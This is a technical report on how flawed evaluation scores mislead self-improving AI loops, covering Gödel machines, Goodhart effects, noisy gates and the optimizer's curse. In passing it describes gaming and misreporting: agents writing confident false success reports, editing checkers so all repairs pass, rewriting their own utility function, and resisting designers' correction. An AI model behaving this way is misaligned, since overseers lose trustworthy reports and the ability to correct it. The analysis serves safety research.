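# How errors in the evaluation function mislead a self-improving AI

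## How a self-improving system uses a score

A self-improving AI system proposes changes to its own instructions, code or training, tests the changed version, and keeps the change if the test goes well. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement when the changes it keeps also help it find further ones. The system judges each change only by a score, a number produced by a procedure its designers built or chose. The score can be wrong, and the system cannot observe whether a change serves what the designers want.

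Wang (2018), in *A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency*, modelled a self-improving system on the assumption that its score was exactly right, and ended by asking how the system would behave if the score were biased, noisy or inconsistent. Most of the work relevant to this question is very recent. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, searched a preprint archive in October 2026 for papers on recursive self-improvement and found 173, 153 of them from that year.

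### One round of the loop

An agent that repairs software faults might consist of a language model, some tools and a page of standing instructions. The version in use is the incumbent. An improver, often the same language model under a different prompt, studies the incumbent and writes a modified version, the candidate. A score function runs the candidate on a set of repair tasks and returns a number, where higher is better. A gate, which is a rule for accepting or rejecting candidates, compares this number with the incumbent's. The greedy gate accepts any candidate with a higher score. An accepted candidate becomes the incumbent, and the next round starts from it.

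The designers want an agent that repairs faults well in all the software it will ever work on. This is the intended objective, and a version's true score measures how well it meets that objective. No part of the loop has access to the true score.

A firm that uses an imperfect rating to pick one supplier out of ten loses, at worst, the difference between the best supplier and the one it picked, and it loses this only once. In a self-improvement loop, the error carries over into later rounds. Suppose that a language model scores the agent by reading its closing reports, and that a candidate in round 5 has learned to end every task with a confident account of its success. The score goes up, although the agent repairs no more faults than before. Round 6 and all later rounds then build on this agent. A later candidate that dropped the habit would lose points, so the greedy gate would tend to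 reject it. The gate can also reject real improvements because the incumbent's score was high by luck.

An error in the score can do more damage when the system can also change its improver. A bad edit to the agent's instructions spoils the next round's starting point, while one to the improver's instructions changes which candidates are generated at all. *Hyperagents* (2026) describes a system that allows edits to the improver and compares it with a run in which the improver stays fixed. The system also keeps an archive of earlier versions as possible starting points. This offers some protection, because an error in one line of descent need not spread to the others.

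### From proofs to test results

One way to keep bad changes out is to demand a proof. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed on paper a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for rewrites, provided that it first proves the rewrite to be useful. The program starts with a set of axioms. They describe its hardware, its own initial code, the costs and rewards of what it does, and whatever its designers know about the environment. They also contain a utility function, typically the reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

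u = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)]

Here r(t) is the reward at time t, T is the end of the machine's life, and E is the expected value. The machine searches possible proofs until it finds one showing that making a particular rewrite now yields higher utility than leaving the code alone. Leaving the code alone includes the option to keep searching and adopt something better later. Schmidhuber's gate is therefore not greedy, since the proof must also show that rewriting now is better than waiting.

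The drawback is that the machine must ignore every improvement whose benefit it cannot prove. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, every sound system of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and many provable statements would take more time or memory to prove than a real machine has. Schmidhuber acknowledges that one can even construct environments in which the machine never proves anything useful.

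Another limit, more important here, is that the proof concerns only the utility function in the axioms. If that function differs from what the designers want, the machine will make provable progress towards the wrong goal. It can replace that function only with one that is provably better according to the old one, so it has no general way of detecting that the old one was wrong. Requiring a proof deals with chance errors in testing but does not correct a mistaken objective.

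Gates that rely on measurement are older than the Gödel machine. In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO modified its own problem-solving rules, but *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that its success depended heavily on a human user who judged the results and pruned the unproductive rules. Schmidhuber's success-story algorithm, from the 1990s, automated this step. At intervals it reviewed the system's past self-modifications and undid those that had not been followed by a lasting rise in the rate of reward. A modification therefore got credit for the later ones it had made possible, and it could still be undone after it had been accepted.

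Self-improving systems returned to measurement with the arrival of large language models, which can write plausible changes to a program. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) says that nobody had a feasible Gödel machine until capable language-model agents arrived, and that the systems that followed dropped the requirement for proof. The best-known of these is *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), whose coding agent rewrites its own code and must show experimental evidence of better performance. This makes the loop practical, because almost any change can be tested but very few can be proved to help. However, the gate will sometimes accept a change that does not raise the true score, which is called a false acceptance.

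Today's systems differ in what they change. Ren and colleagues describe an agent as a foundation model (a large network trained on broad data, such as a language model) inside a scaffold of prompts, memory, tools and control code. Some systems retrain the model, which changes its weights, the numbers set during training. Others edit only the scaffold, which is typically faster and easier to reverse.

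The scoring varies as well. Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies that call their own system recursively self-improving. In 65 of them a test program, a simulator or a known answer can settle whether an output is correct, while the other 25 include open-ended work that people or models have to grade. In 34 of the 90, the signal that steers the loop includes the opinion of a judge, meaning a model that scores another model's output or its own. In 14 the system also changes its own evaluator, grading criteria or tests. (An AI assistant did much of the classifying and people checked only part of it, so these counts are approximate.)

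### True score, bias and noise

To see how a score can go wrong, it helps to split it into parts. Chen and colleagues write the score of a version as

score = true score + bias + noise

Bias is the systematic error that would remain after averaging the score over infinitely many repeats of the evaluation, with fresh runs and fresh tasks. Noise is the chance error that this averaging would remove. The formula assumes that the score and the true score are on the same scale, such as the percentage of tasks solved.

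Suppose the software agent faces 100 tasks drawn at random from all those it might meet. An automatic checker marks each repair as right or wrong, but it passes some faulty repairs that suppress the error message. The candidate often makes such repairs, while the incumbent never does.

| | Incumbent | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| True score (% of all possible tasks) | 60 | 58 |
| Bias from the checker's flaw | 0 | +4 |
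| Luck in which tasks came up | +2 | +1 |
| Luck in this particular run | −1 | +2 |
| Score on the 100 tasks | 61 | 65 |

A greedy gate accepts the candidate even though it is really two points worse. The flaw does harm here because it favours one version over the other. If the checker had given both versions four extra points, the bias would have cancelled out in the comparison.

The table lists two kinds of luck. One is run-to-run noise. Language models usually work with some randomness, so the same agent may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. The other comes from the sample of tasks. The 100 tasks may happen to suit the agent better than the average task does, and repeating them doesn't remove that advantage.

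Suppose half of all possible tasks are easy, and the agent solves each with probability 0.9, while the other half are hard, and it solves each with probability 0.3. Its true score is then 60. A single run on 100 random tasks has a standard deviation (the typical size of a chance error) of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or 4.9 points. If every run uses the same tasks, the standard deviation is 3.9 points. The random choice of tasks contributes 3.0 points, since the squares of the two parts add up to the square of the whole. For example, if the sample had 55 easy tasks and 45 hard ones, the agent's long-run average on those tasks would be 63.

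Running the agent ten times on the same 100 tasks cuts the run-to-run part of the score's standard error from 3.9 to 1.2 points. The part that comes from the choice of tasks stays at 3.0, so the total is 3.2. Running the agent once on each of 1,000 different tasks takes the same number of attempts and would bring the total down to about 1.5.

Testing two versions on the same tasks removes part of the sampling luck, because an easy set of tasks raises both scores. Some luck remains because some tasks suit one version more than the other. If the loop uses the same 100 tasks in every round, a candidate that happens to fit them keeps its advantage each time the loop tests it. The loop can't distinguish this advantage from a real gain without new tasks, which is one reason for an audit, an evaluation that plays no part in the loop's choices.

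### Inconsistent scores

Bias and noise describe how far a score is from the true score. Inconsistency is a different problem, and the term has more than one meaning in this field.

A scorer may fail to give a stable ranking. A judge that compares versions in pairs may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No set of individual scores could reproduce those preferences, and a greedy gate could cycle through the three versions forever, recording an improvement at each step. A ranking can also shift because the scorer itself changes during the run, which Chen and colleagues call criterion drift. Once a loop has altered its own judge, scores from different rounds are no longer on the same scale, and they may rise only because the judge has become more generous.

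Wang calls a score consistent if it ranks versions by how many further rounds, on average, the loop would need to get from each of them to the best possible version. By that standard, even a flawless measure of present skill can be inconsistent. Suppose version A solves 70% of all tasks but proposes poor changes, while version B solves 65% and proposes excellent ones. The gate keeps A, and the loop takes longer to reach the best version than it would have from B. More tasks or a better checker would not help, because the score already measures present skill accurately but does not measure the ability to improve.

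### Goodhart's law

All of this belongs to a wider family of problems with measures. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, take as their starting point, is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four ways in which this happens:

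- *Regressional*: selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for the error in it. A loop that keeps the best of fifty candidates will probably keep one that had a lucky run, and its score will overstate its true score.
- *Extremal*: selection pushes the measure into a range where its usual relation to the goal no longer holds. A judge that grades reports of one to three pages sensibly may give high marks to anything at forty pages, and the loop eventually produces forty pages.
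- *Causal*: acting on the measure breaks the link that made it informative. Careful agents both run many tests and repair many faults, so a score function might give credit for the number of tests; an improver can then add trivial tests, which raises the count and repairs nothing.
- *Adversarial*: an agent with goals of its own exploits the measure. A model whose training has rewarded it for getting past the gate might edit the checker so that every repair passes.

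A self-improvement loop is vulnerable to all four kinds of Goodhart effect. The gate selects among finished candidates, and selection alone is enough to cause the regressional and extremal kinds. The improver intervenes by writing new versions, often with past scores in view. This can cause the causal kind and, if the improver or the candidate has aims of its own, the adversarial kind.

These effects are not equally dangerous. Manheim and Garrabrant regard the regressional effect as unavoidable with any inexact measure, whereas *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as seemingly the easiest to beat. Both can be right, because the overstatement is predictable and can be discounted. If the candidates' true scores typically vary by 2 points and the noise by 4.9 points, both following a bell curve, a candidate that scores 7 points above average is probably about 1 point better than average, which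 is disappointing but still an improvement. With the extremal effect, even a small improvement isn't assured, because behaviour can change sharply with little or no warning.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang similarly distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which optimizing the measure further stops helping the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that which form applies depends on how often very large gaps between the measure and the goal occur. When the distribution of these gaps has a long tail, the highest-scoring versions of the system may be worse than the version it started with.

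## What scoring errors do to convergence in exact models

Wang's 2018 model reduces a self-improving system to its proposals and its gate. The model is small enough to calculate exactly where a run ends up, with either a correct or a faulty score.

### Wang's model and its score

The model has a finite set of programs. Each program is a list of the probabilities that it will propose each program in the set, including itself, as the next version. In each round, the incumbent draws a candidate from its list and a greedy gate compares their scores, though in this model lower is better. Wang assumes that proposals depend only on the incumbent, so the sequence of incumbents is a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on its present one.

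His example has four programs:

| Incumbent | Proposes p1 | Proposes p2 | Proposes p3 | Proposes p4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | 97% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| p2 | 75% | 0 | 25% | 0 |
| p3 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| p4 | 0 | 58% | 0 | 42% |

Wang's consistent score ranks programs by the average number of rounds they need to reach the best program, p1. The number of rounds depends on which candidates the gate accepts, and this depends on the score. Wang avoids a circular definition by scoring one program at a time, starting with p1.

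1. Give p1 the score 0, and suppose that the gate accepts nothing else. Then p2 needs 1/0.75 = 4/3 rounds on average and p3 needs 1/0.25 = 4. Since p4 never proposes p1, it would wait forever. The smallest of these numbers belongs to p2, so p2 gets the score 4/3 permanently.
2. Now let the gate accept p2 as well. If x is the average number of rounds from p3, then x = 1 + ¼ × 0 + ¼ × 4/3 + ½x, which gives x = 8/3. From p4 the loop needs 1/0.58 = 1.72 rounds to reach p2 and another 4/3 to reach p1, or 3.06 in total. The smaller number belongs to p3, so p3 gets the score 8/3.
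3. Only p4 remains. It never proposes p3, so its score stays at about 3.06.

Wang proves that this procedure always assigns scores in increasing order, so a later step never invalidates an earlier one. It also follows that every program except the best has some chance of proposing one with a better score, so a loop that uses the consistent score cannot get stuck.

He then tested how quickly such a loop finds the best program in sets of 2 to 2²⁰ (about a million) randomly generated programs. Every run started from the one program in its set that proposed all the others with equal probability. Each of the rest could propose only a random selection of 10 to 100 programs. The average number of rounds needed to reach the best program grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of programs (R² = 0.983 for a straight-line fit). In the largest set, all 100 runs of one system reached the best program.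 Drawing programs at random from that set would take about a million attempts on average.

Wang computed the scores in advance, which he acknowledges takes longer than searching through every program to find the best one. The simulations therefore show how fast a loop could be if it had a consistent score, but they don't provide a practical way to get one. Wang suggests judging programs by their performance on tasks that can be checked, but such a score may lack the properties he proved, so his paper ends with the open question about biased, noisy or inconsistent scores.

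### The four programs with a faulty score

Wang did not work out any cases with scoring errors. The figures in this section are new calculations for this report, based on his four programs.

**Bias.** Suppose the score overrates p4, ranking it second behind p1, but leaves the other programs in their correct order. From p3, the loop now moves to p1, p2 or p4 with equal probability. A run that moves to p2 later reaches p1. A run that moves to p4 can never leave, because p4 proposes only itself and p2, which now scores lower. One third of runs from p3 therefore never reach the best program.

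The runs that still reach p1 take 2 rounds on average, compared with 8/3 under the correct score. This is because some runs that would have rejected p4 and continued are now stuck and left out of the average. A designer who looked only at completed runs would conclude that the faulty score worked faster.

The size of the bias matters only where it changes the order of the programs. The true score of p4 is 3.06. If the bias lowers it to 2, p4 moves ahead of p3 but stays behind p2, so a run that enters p4 can still leave, and the average from p3 rises only from 2.67 to 2.80 rounds. A gradually increasing bias therefore does almost no harm until it brings p4 below 4/3. At that point p4 overtakes p2, runs that enter p4 can no longer leave, and a third of the runs fail.

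**Noise.** Now suppose the ranking is correct, but each comparison between two different programs is reversed with probability 0.1, independently in every round. The loop no longer settles, since even p1 sometimes loses to a worse candidate, but it still spends 99.2% of its time at p1 in the long run. The incumbent p1 proposes a different program in only 3% of rounds, and the gate wrongly accepts one tenth of these, so p1 stays in place for 333 rounds on average. Once replaced, it returns in about 2.7 rounds.

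This resilience depends on p1's proposals. If p1 proposed all four programs with equal probability, it would last only 13 rounds on average, and its share of the time would fall to 83.3%. The consistent scores would be the same in both cases, because they measure only the time needed to reach p1, not how long the loop then keeps it.

Noise can undo some of the harm from bias. If p4 wrongly ranks second and chance also reverses one comparison in ten, a run stuck at p4 will eventually move to p2 by mistake. Every run then reaches p1, after 8.4 rounds on average from p3, and the loop spends 97.2% of its time there. In *Analysing the Robustness of Evolutionary Algorithms to Noise*, Sudholt (2018) constructed a much larger search problem with many local optima (solutions that beat all their neighbours without being the best overall) and proved that noise also helps a simple search program escape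 from them.

**Contradictory preferences.** Wang's question also covers inconsistency, and the outcome depends on the kind of inconsistency. Suppose a judge always prefers p1, but also prefers p4 to p3, p2 to p4 and p3 to p2. The loop can now cycle from p3 to p4 to p2 and back to p3. It still reaches p1, in 3.84 rounds on average from p3, because every cycle passes through p2, which proposes p1 three times out of four. If none of the programs in the cycle ever proposed p1, the loop would never leave it.

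The trap at p4 also illustrates inconsistency as Wang defines it, because even a perfect measure of present skill would create the trap if p4 really were the second-best program at the designers' tasks.

### How much noise a longer search can bear

The noise calculation works for any loop that can both improve and get worse. If a run that is away from its goal reaches it with probability a in each round, and a run at the goal leaves it with probability b, the long-run share of time at the goal is a/(a + b). *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* (2025) applies such a two-state chain to a language model that repeatedly checks and revises its own answer. Even with unreliable checking, most answers will eventually be correct if the model is more likely to correct a wrong answer than to spoil a correct one. Progress may be very slow, however. If a is 3% and b is 1%, the share of correct answers approaches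 75%, but the gap to 75% takes 17 rounds to halve.

A two-state chain does not show how far the loop falls back when it makes a mistake. Research on evolutionary algorithms, which improve solutions by random variation and selection, gives exact results for searches with many steps. The simplest of these algorithms keeps one string of n bits, flips a bit at random to make a candidate, and accepts the candidate if it is no worse. A standard test problem, LeadingOnes, scores a string by the number of ones before its first zero. Researchers model noise by flipping one random bit, with probability q, in the copy being evaluated.

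The effect of this noise depends on whether the gate scores the incumbent afresh in every round or stores its first score. Fresh scoring prevents one lucky result from lasting, but Sudholt proved that with fresh scoring the expected running time stays polynomial in n only if the noise probability is at most of the order of (log n)/n². For 100 bits this expression is about 0.0005, though the theorem does not fix the constant in front of it.

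*Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It* (Antipov and Doerr, 2024) analyses the same algorithm with stored scores and proves that the expected number of rounds is at most about (1 + q)n²/(1 − q)². For 100 bits, the bound is about 10,000 rounds without noise (q = 0), 13,600 if noise affects one evaluation in ten (q = 0.1), and 60,000 if it affects half of them (q = 0.5).

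Fresh scoring does badly because it re-scores a good incumbent every round, and any of those scores can be too low. One low score can make a nearly finished string look poor, and the gate may then accept a much worse candidate. A stored score can be too high, which makes the gate reject real improvements for a while, but this ends when the search finds a string whose true score matches the stored one.

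Self-improving AI systems may still need to retest the incumbent. Antipov and Doerr proved their result for LeadingOnes, where a single correct flip always brings an improvement. They expect it to extend to other problems if the candidates vary more than the noise does. An AI system whose candidates typically differ by 2 points, on a test with a chance error of 4.9 points, does not meet that condition. An incumbent with a very lucky score might then keep the loop from accepting better candidates for a long time.

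### Scores that rise while the system gets worse

In the four-program example, bias stops the loop at a poor program. It can also lead a loop to steadily worse programs. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove this in *The Self-Improvement Problem* for a score that counts a task as solved only if the program finishes it within a time limit. The designers, however, want as many tasks solved as possible, however long each one takes.

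Suppose a program solves all 100 tasks in a set, but too slowly to meet the time limit. Its measured score is 0 and its true score is 100. The first update makes the program fast enough on one task but causes it to fail another. The gate accepts the update because the measured score rises to 1, even though the true score falls to 99. After 50 such updates, the program solves 50 tasks quickly and fails the other 50. Every round has raised the measured score and lowered the true score, and both are now 50.

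The gate's comparisons in this example are perfectly accurate by its own measure, with no noise and no program trying to deceive it. Retesting with the same time limit would never reveal the loss, but one test with a longer limit would. Moser and colleagues therefore suggest keeping a short limit for routine rounds and occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer one.

Removing the time limit would create a different problem. Moser and colleagues also show that no automatic gate that always reaches a decision can accept every real improvement and reject every other possible program. For any such gate, they construct a candidate that runs the gate on itself, then fails the task if the gate accepts it and succeeds if the gate rejects it. A time limit shorter than the gate's own running time prevents this, because the candidate cannot finish in time. The theorem rules out a guarantee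 over all programs, but it doesn't establish how well a gate may do on the candidates a real improver is likely to produce.

A self-improvement loop can also undermine its own evidence by making the system more flexible. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies systems that change what they are able to learn. In one example, the system classifies numbers as positive or negative cases by the sign of a polynomial, and it may raise the polynomial's degree whenever this improves its utility on the data it has. Each increase can look like progress, but a polynomial of degree 19 can fit any labels on 20 distinct numbers, even random ones, so a perfect score on 20 examples at that degree would be no evidence that the system can classify new cases.

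Their main theorem is that a learning guarantee valid for every possible distribution of data still holds after self-modification if and only if there is a fixed limit on the flexibility of everything the system can turn itself into. Flexibility is measured by the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the available classifiers can label in every possible way. The theorem assumes that examples come independently from one unchanging source. It implies that checking each change separately isn't enough if the sequence of changes has no limit.

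### Agents that judge their own modifications

In all these models, the gate is outside the programs it compares. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) instead studies an agent that decides for itself whether to change. At each step, the agent chooses an action in the world and the policy (a rule for choosing actions) or utility function that it will use from the next step on. The utility function rates each step from 0 to 1. The agent maximises the expected sum of these ratings, with each step counting γ times as much as the one before it, where the discount factor γ is less than 1.

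Whether self-modification is safe depends on how the agent calculates the value of its possible futures. Everitt and colleagues compare three methods:

- A *hedonistic* agent rates each future by the utility function that it will have by then. Its best plan is to install a function that always returns 1. In their example, an agent that is supposed to play chess through a text interface finds a bug that lets it rewrite its utility function, and it no longer has any reason to play well.
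- An *ignorant* agent uses its present utility function, but calculates as if its present policy would choose all its future actions. Every self-modification then appears to make no difference, and the agent may adopt a disastrous one by accident.
- A *realistic* agent also uses its present utility function, and it takes into account what the modified agent would actually do. It can see that an agent with a constant utility function would play bad chess, so it rejects that change.

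Everitt and colleagues (2016) prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every later policy it adopts will choose equally good actions, as judged by the original utility function. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, had already argued that an agent that can change its utility function will choose not to. His result established that some optimal agent does not modify itself, while the 2016 theorem covers all optimal agents, including those that break ties between equally good choices at random.

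The theorem needs strong assumptions. The agent must choose perfectly and know the consequences of every modification. Modifications must not affect what the agent observes or earn any utility in themselves. The guarantee covers only situations that the agent reaches under its policy, and it does not rule out tampering outside the agent. For example, a realistic chess player would keep its utility function but might still alter the program that reports who has won.

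A realistic agent preserves its original utility function even if that function is wrong. This limitation, which Schmidhuber's Gödel machine shares, is the more serious one for a system with a faulty score. Everitt and colleagues add that the agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct the function. A loop that alters its own judge and then relies on the new judge's scores has the opposite weakness and resembles the hedonistic agent.

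### Which imperfections compound

No real agent chooses perfectly. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) gave the realistic agent four kinds of imperfection, each with a fixed maximum size, and calculated its worst-case loss of future utility after t steps of self-modification.

The table shows the formulas worked out with specific numbers. In every row but the last, the discount factor is 0.99, so a perfect agent could expect at most 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 units of future utility at any time.

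| Imperfection | Size in this example | Limit on the loss | Grows through self-modification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imperfect choices | 1 unit of total discounted utility at the start | 1 at first, 2.7 after 100 steps, 7.5 after 200, all 100 after about 460 | Yes |
| Wrong utility function | At most 0.01 per step | 2 | No |
| Wrong beliefs about the world | Probabilities off by at most 0.01 | 99.5 | No |
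| Too much discounting | 0.99 when the correct factor is 0.999 | 867 out of 1,000 | No |

Imperfect choices compound because of discounting. A loss of δ units at step t counts for only γ^(t−1) × δ at step 1. An agent that tolerates a loss of ε at the start therefore tolerates a loss of up to ε/γ^(t−1) at step t, capped at the most it could lose. Tětek and colleagues give an example that comes close to this limit. With the numbers in the table, the agent could do perfect work for 459 steps and then hand over to successors that earn nothing from then on. Valued at step 1, this plan loses less than 1 unit. An equally imperfect agent that cannot modify itself would stay within 1 unit of the best possible result at every step.

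A wrong utility function has a different effect if the agent still chooses perfectly. The agent then pursues a slightly wrong goal without error, and by the theorem of Everitt and colleagues, its successors will pursue the same goal equally well. The agent may overrate its chosen policy and underrate the best one, so the loss formula, 2ε/(1 − γ), includes the error twice. Self-modification does not add to this loss. The same reasoning covers wrong beliefs and wrong discounting, as long as the agent's choices are otherwise perfect. If its choices are also imperfect, the total loss can again grow exponentially.

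An error that does not compound may still be ruinous from the start. In the table, the limit on the loss from wrong beliefs is almost the entire 100 units, and Tětek and colleagues show that the worst case reaches at least half of their limit. Small errors in judging each step add up over a long plan, whether or not the agent modifies itself.

Their result on utility functions assumes that the error stays below ε in every situation the agent could ever reach, so it doesn't show that a biased score is fairly harmless in general. The time-limited score of Moser and colleagues badly violates this assumption, since it gives 0 to a program that solves every task. A learned judge may also violate it if it is accurate on ordinary outputs but wildly wrong on strange ones that only a heavily optimised system would produce.

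The growth of imperfect choices that Tětek and colleagues calculate is a worst case, and they stress that a typical agent need not do so badly. They assume that the agent can modify itself without limit and that no human corrects it. In the four-program example, the noisy gate also makes imperfect choices, but the loop recovers from nearly all of them within a few rounds because the gate compares programs again in every round, by the same correct ranking, and p1 remains within reach. The worst-case agent has no such outside check, because each new policy also evaluates the next change.

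## How noise makes useless changes look like progress

In the four-program example, noise did little lasting harm because the loop could always reach the best program, which seldom proposed a replacement. A real improver may go for long stretches without proposing a change that helps. A loop that tests enough useless changes will find some that score well by luck, and a greedy gate accepts them.

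### Why the highest score is usually too high

When companies bid for an oil field, each estimates what the field is worth, and the highest estimate tends to win. Even if the estimates are right on average, the winner's is probably too high. Economists call this the winner's curse. The same thing happens to anyone who picks the option with the highest estimated value, even without rival bidders. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, traces the name for this more general effect to a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler.

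In the simplest example, three options are all worth zero. Each estimate of an option's value is unbiased and has a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so a person who picks that option should expect to be disappointed by that amount. The expected disappointment is 1.03 with four options and 1.54 with ten.

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that also covers options of different value. Let A be the option with the highest estimate and B the option that is truly best. A's estimate is at least as high as B's, and A's true value is no higher than B's, so A's error (its estimate minus its true value) is at least as high as B's. B is the same option however the estimates turn out, and its error averages zero. A's error therefore averages zero or more.

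The curse weakens when the options clearly differ. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: “The Optimizer’s Curse”*, give figures for three options whose true values are equally spaced:

| Gap between neighbouring options (in standard deviations of the noise) | Expected disappointment | Chance of picking the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
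| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

Their original paper had put the disappointment for a gap of 1 at only 0.22, because of an error in the simulation. The row for 0.4 roughly matches the software agent, whose candidates differ by about 2 points on a test with a chance error of 4.9 points. A loop that picks the highest-scoring of three such candidates gets the best one half the time, and it overstates the chosen candidate's score by about 3.8 points.

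Smith and Winkler correct for this by combining each estimate with a prior expectation about how much the options differ. In the earlier example of regressional Goodhart, this correction reduced a lead of 7 points over the average candidate, measured on about 100 tasks, to about 1 point. It would reduce a lead of 4 points on 1,000 tasks only to about 2.5 points, so the candidate with the smaller measured lead is the better choice. But if all candidates face the same number of tasks, the correction shrinks every lead in the same proportion, so the designers get a more realistic estimate of the winner but the loop still picks the same one. Ben-Haim also points to the practical difficulty that somebody has to supply the prior.

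### A loop in which nothing helps

Chen and colleagues work out the extreme case, in which no proposal is any better or worse than the initial system. A loop scores the initial system and then N proposals. The errors in the scores are independent and follow the same continuous distribution. The gate is greedy, and the incumbent is not rescored.

Under these rules, the incumbent is always the version with the highest score so far. The first proposal gets in if it beats the initial system, which happens half the time. The second must beat two earlier scores. Since all three scores come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the highest, and the chance is one third. Proposal number i similarly gets in with probability 1/(i + 1). The expected number of accepted proposals is therefore

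1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … + 1/(N + 1)

This sum grows slowly but never stops growing. It comes to 2.9 for 25 proposals, 4.2 for 99, and 6.5 for 1,000.

The apparent gain is the highest score minus the first version's score. If the errors are normally distributed, the average apparent gain is their standard deviation times the expected maximum of N + 1 standard normal values, where N is the number of proposals. For 99 proposals, this maximum is 2.51. If the agent solves half of all tasks and each version is tested on 100 new ones, the standard deviation is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points. The apparent gain then averages about 12.5 points, although no version is better than the first.

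| Useless proposals tested | Average number accepted | Average apparent gain (points) | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.9 | 7.7 | 0 |
| 25 | 2.9 | 9.9 | 0 |
| 99 | 4.2 | 12.5 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 6.5 | 16.2 | 0 |

(Real scores on 100 tasks are whole numbers, so ties occur and the gate accepts slightly fewer proposals.)

A chart of these scores would look like real progress. More than 60% of the apparent gain over 99 proposals comes from the first nine, and then the curve flattens, as it would if the improver had found the easy improvements first. The inflation depends on the total number of candidates the loop scores, so ten rounds with ten candidates each inflate the result as much as a hundred rounds with one.

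An audit on new tasks would find an average gain of zero, as long as the audit's errors average zero for every version the loop might select. Chen and colleagues also suggest a null control, which runs the same loop with shuffled feedback or with proposals that cannot help. Any gain measured in the control run estimates how much selection alone contributes to the gain measured in the original run.

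The stored score also makes the loop reject real improvements. Once the incumbent's score stands at 62.5, a candidate that really is 2 points better has only a 1.8% chance of beating it on 100 new tasks, compared with 0.6% for a useless candidate. The loop then accepts almost no changes, and its designers may conclude that the improver can no longer find good ones.

Scoring the incumbent afresh in every round avoids this. The better candidate then wins 61% of the time, but a useless one wins 50% of the time, so the gate accepts about half of all candidates. This is harmless only if the useless candidates are no worse than the incumbent. If every candidate were 1 point worse than the version it came from, the gate would still accept about 44% of them, and the agent could lose more than 40 points in 100 rounds. With a stored score, the same loop would accept only a few of them.

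### When versions share their luck

Chen and colleagues present the null loop as a reference point, not as a bound on what real loops do. Its main simplification is to treat the errors as independent, although versions tested on the same tasks have some of their error in common.

Suppose any two scores have the same correlation ρ and the errors still follow a bell curve. Each error then consists of a common part, which cancels out in every comparison, and an individual part, whose standard deviation is √(1 − ρ) times that of the whole error. With a correlation of 0.75, this standard deviation is half the original, so the apparent gain from 99 useless proposals falls from 12.5 to about 6.3 points. The gate still accepts 4.2 of them on average, because the individual parts determine which version scores highest, whatever their size. The scores all tie only if the correlation is perfect, in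 which case the gate accepts nothing.

Errors can also be correlated from one round to the next, which makes matters worse. A candidate is usually a modified copy of the incumbent, so it may inherit the incumbent's good luck on a fixed set of tasks. Suppose each useless edit shifts the score on those tasks by a random amount, typically 1 point up or down, without changing the true score. The gate accepts the upward half of these shifts, so the score rises by an average of 0.4 points per round. After 50 rounds, the apparent gain is about 20 points. With independent errors, it would be only about 11 points, and the growth would already have slowed. Growth from inherited luck must also slow eventually, because the agent runs out of tasks on which it can still be lucky, but by then the score may be a poor guide to performance on other tasks. The next section covers rules for limiting this reuse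 of a benchmark, along with statistical gates.

### How many tasks a small gain requires

More tasks reduce the noise, but slowly. A designer might want the gate to accept a useless candidate at most 5% of the time (a one-sided 5% level) and to accept one that is 2 points better 80% of the time (80% power). Suppose both versions solve about half of all tasks, and each is tested on its own n independent tasks.

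1. The difference between the two scores has a standard error of √(0.5/n).
2. To keep false acceptances at 5%, the gate must demand a lead of at least 1.645 standard errors.
3. For a truly better candidate to reach that lead 80% of the time, its real advantage must be another 0.842 standard errors larger.
4. Two points must therefore equal 2.487 standard errors, so the standard error can be at most 0.80 points. This requires about 7,700 tasks per version.

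Halving the gain quadruples the number of tasks:

| True gain to detect, near a 50% success rate | Independent tasks per version |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 300 |
| 5 points | 1,200 |
| 2 points | 7,700 |
| 1 point | 31,000 |

Each version needs this many different tasks, not repeats of the same 100. Testing both versions on the same tasks can reduce the number if the versions mostly succeed and fail on the same ones. The number also falls as the success rate moves away from 50%. An agent that already solves 90% of its tasks needs only about 2,500 to show a gain of 2 points.

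With 100 tasks per version, a gate at the 5% significance level would accept a candidate only if it scored almost 12 points higher than the current version. A candidate that is really 2 points better would pass only 9% of the time, so the gate would reject nearly all improvements of that size along with most useless changes.

Even 7,700 tasks per version may not be enough if useful proposals are rare. Suppose 5 in every 100 proposals bring a real gain of 2 points and the other 95 do nothing. On average, the gate accepts 4 of the 5 useful proposals and 4.75 (5%) of the 95 useless ones, so more than half of the accepted changes are useless. With a greedy gate that retests the incumbent on 100 tasks, only about 6% of the accepted changes are useful, hardly more than the 5% among all proposals.

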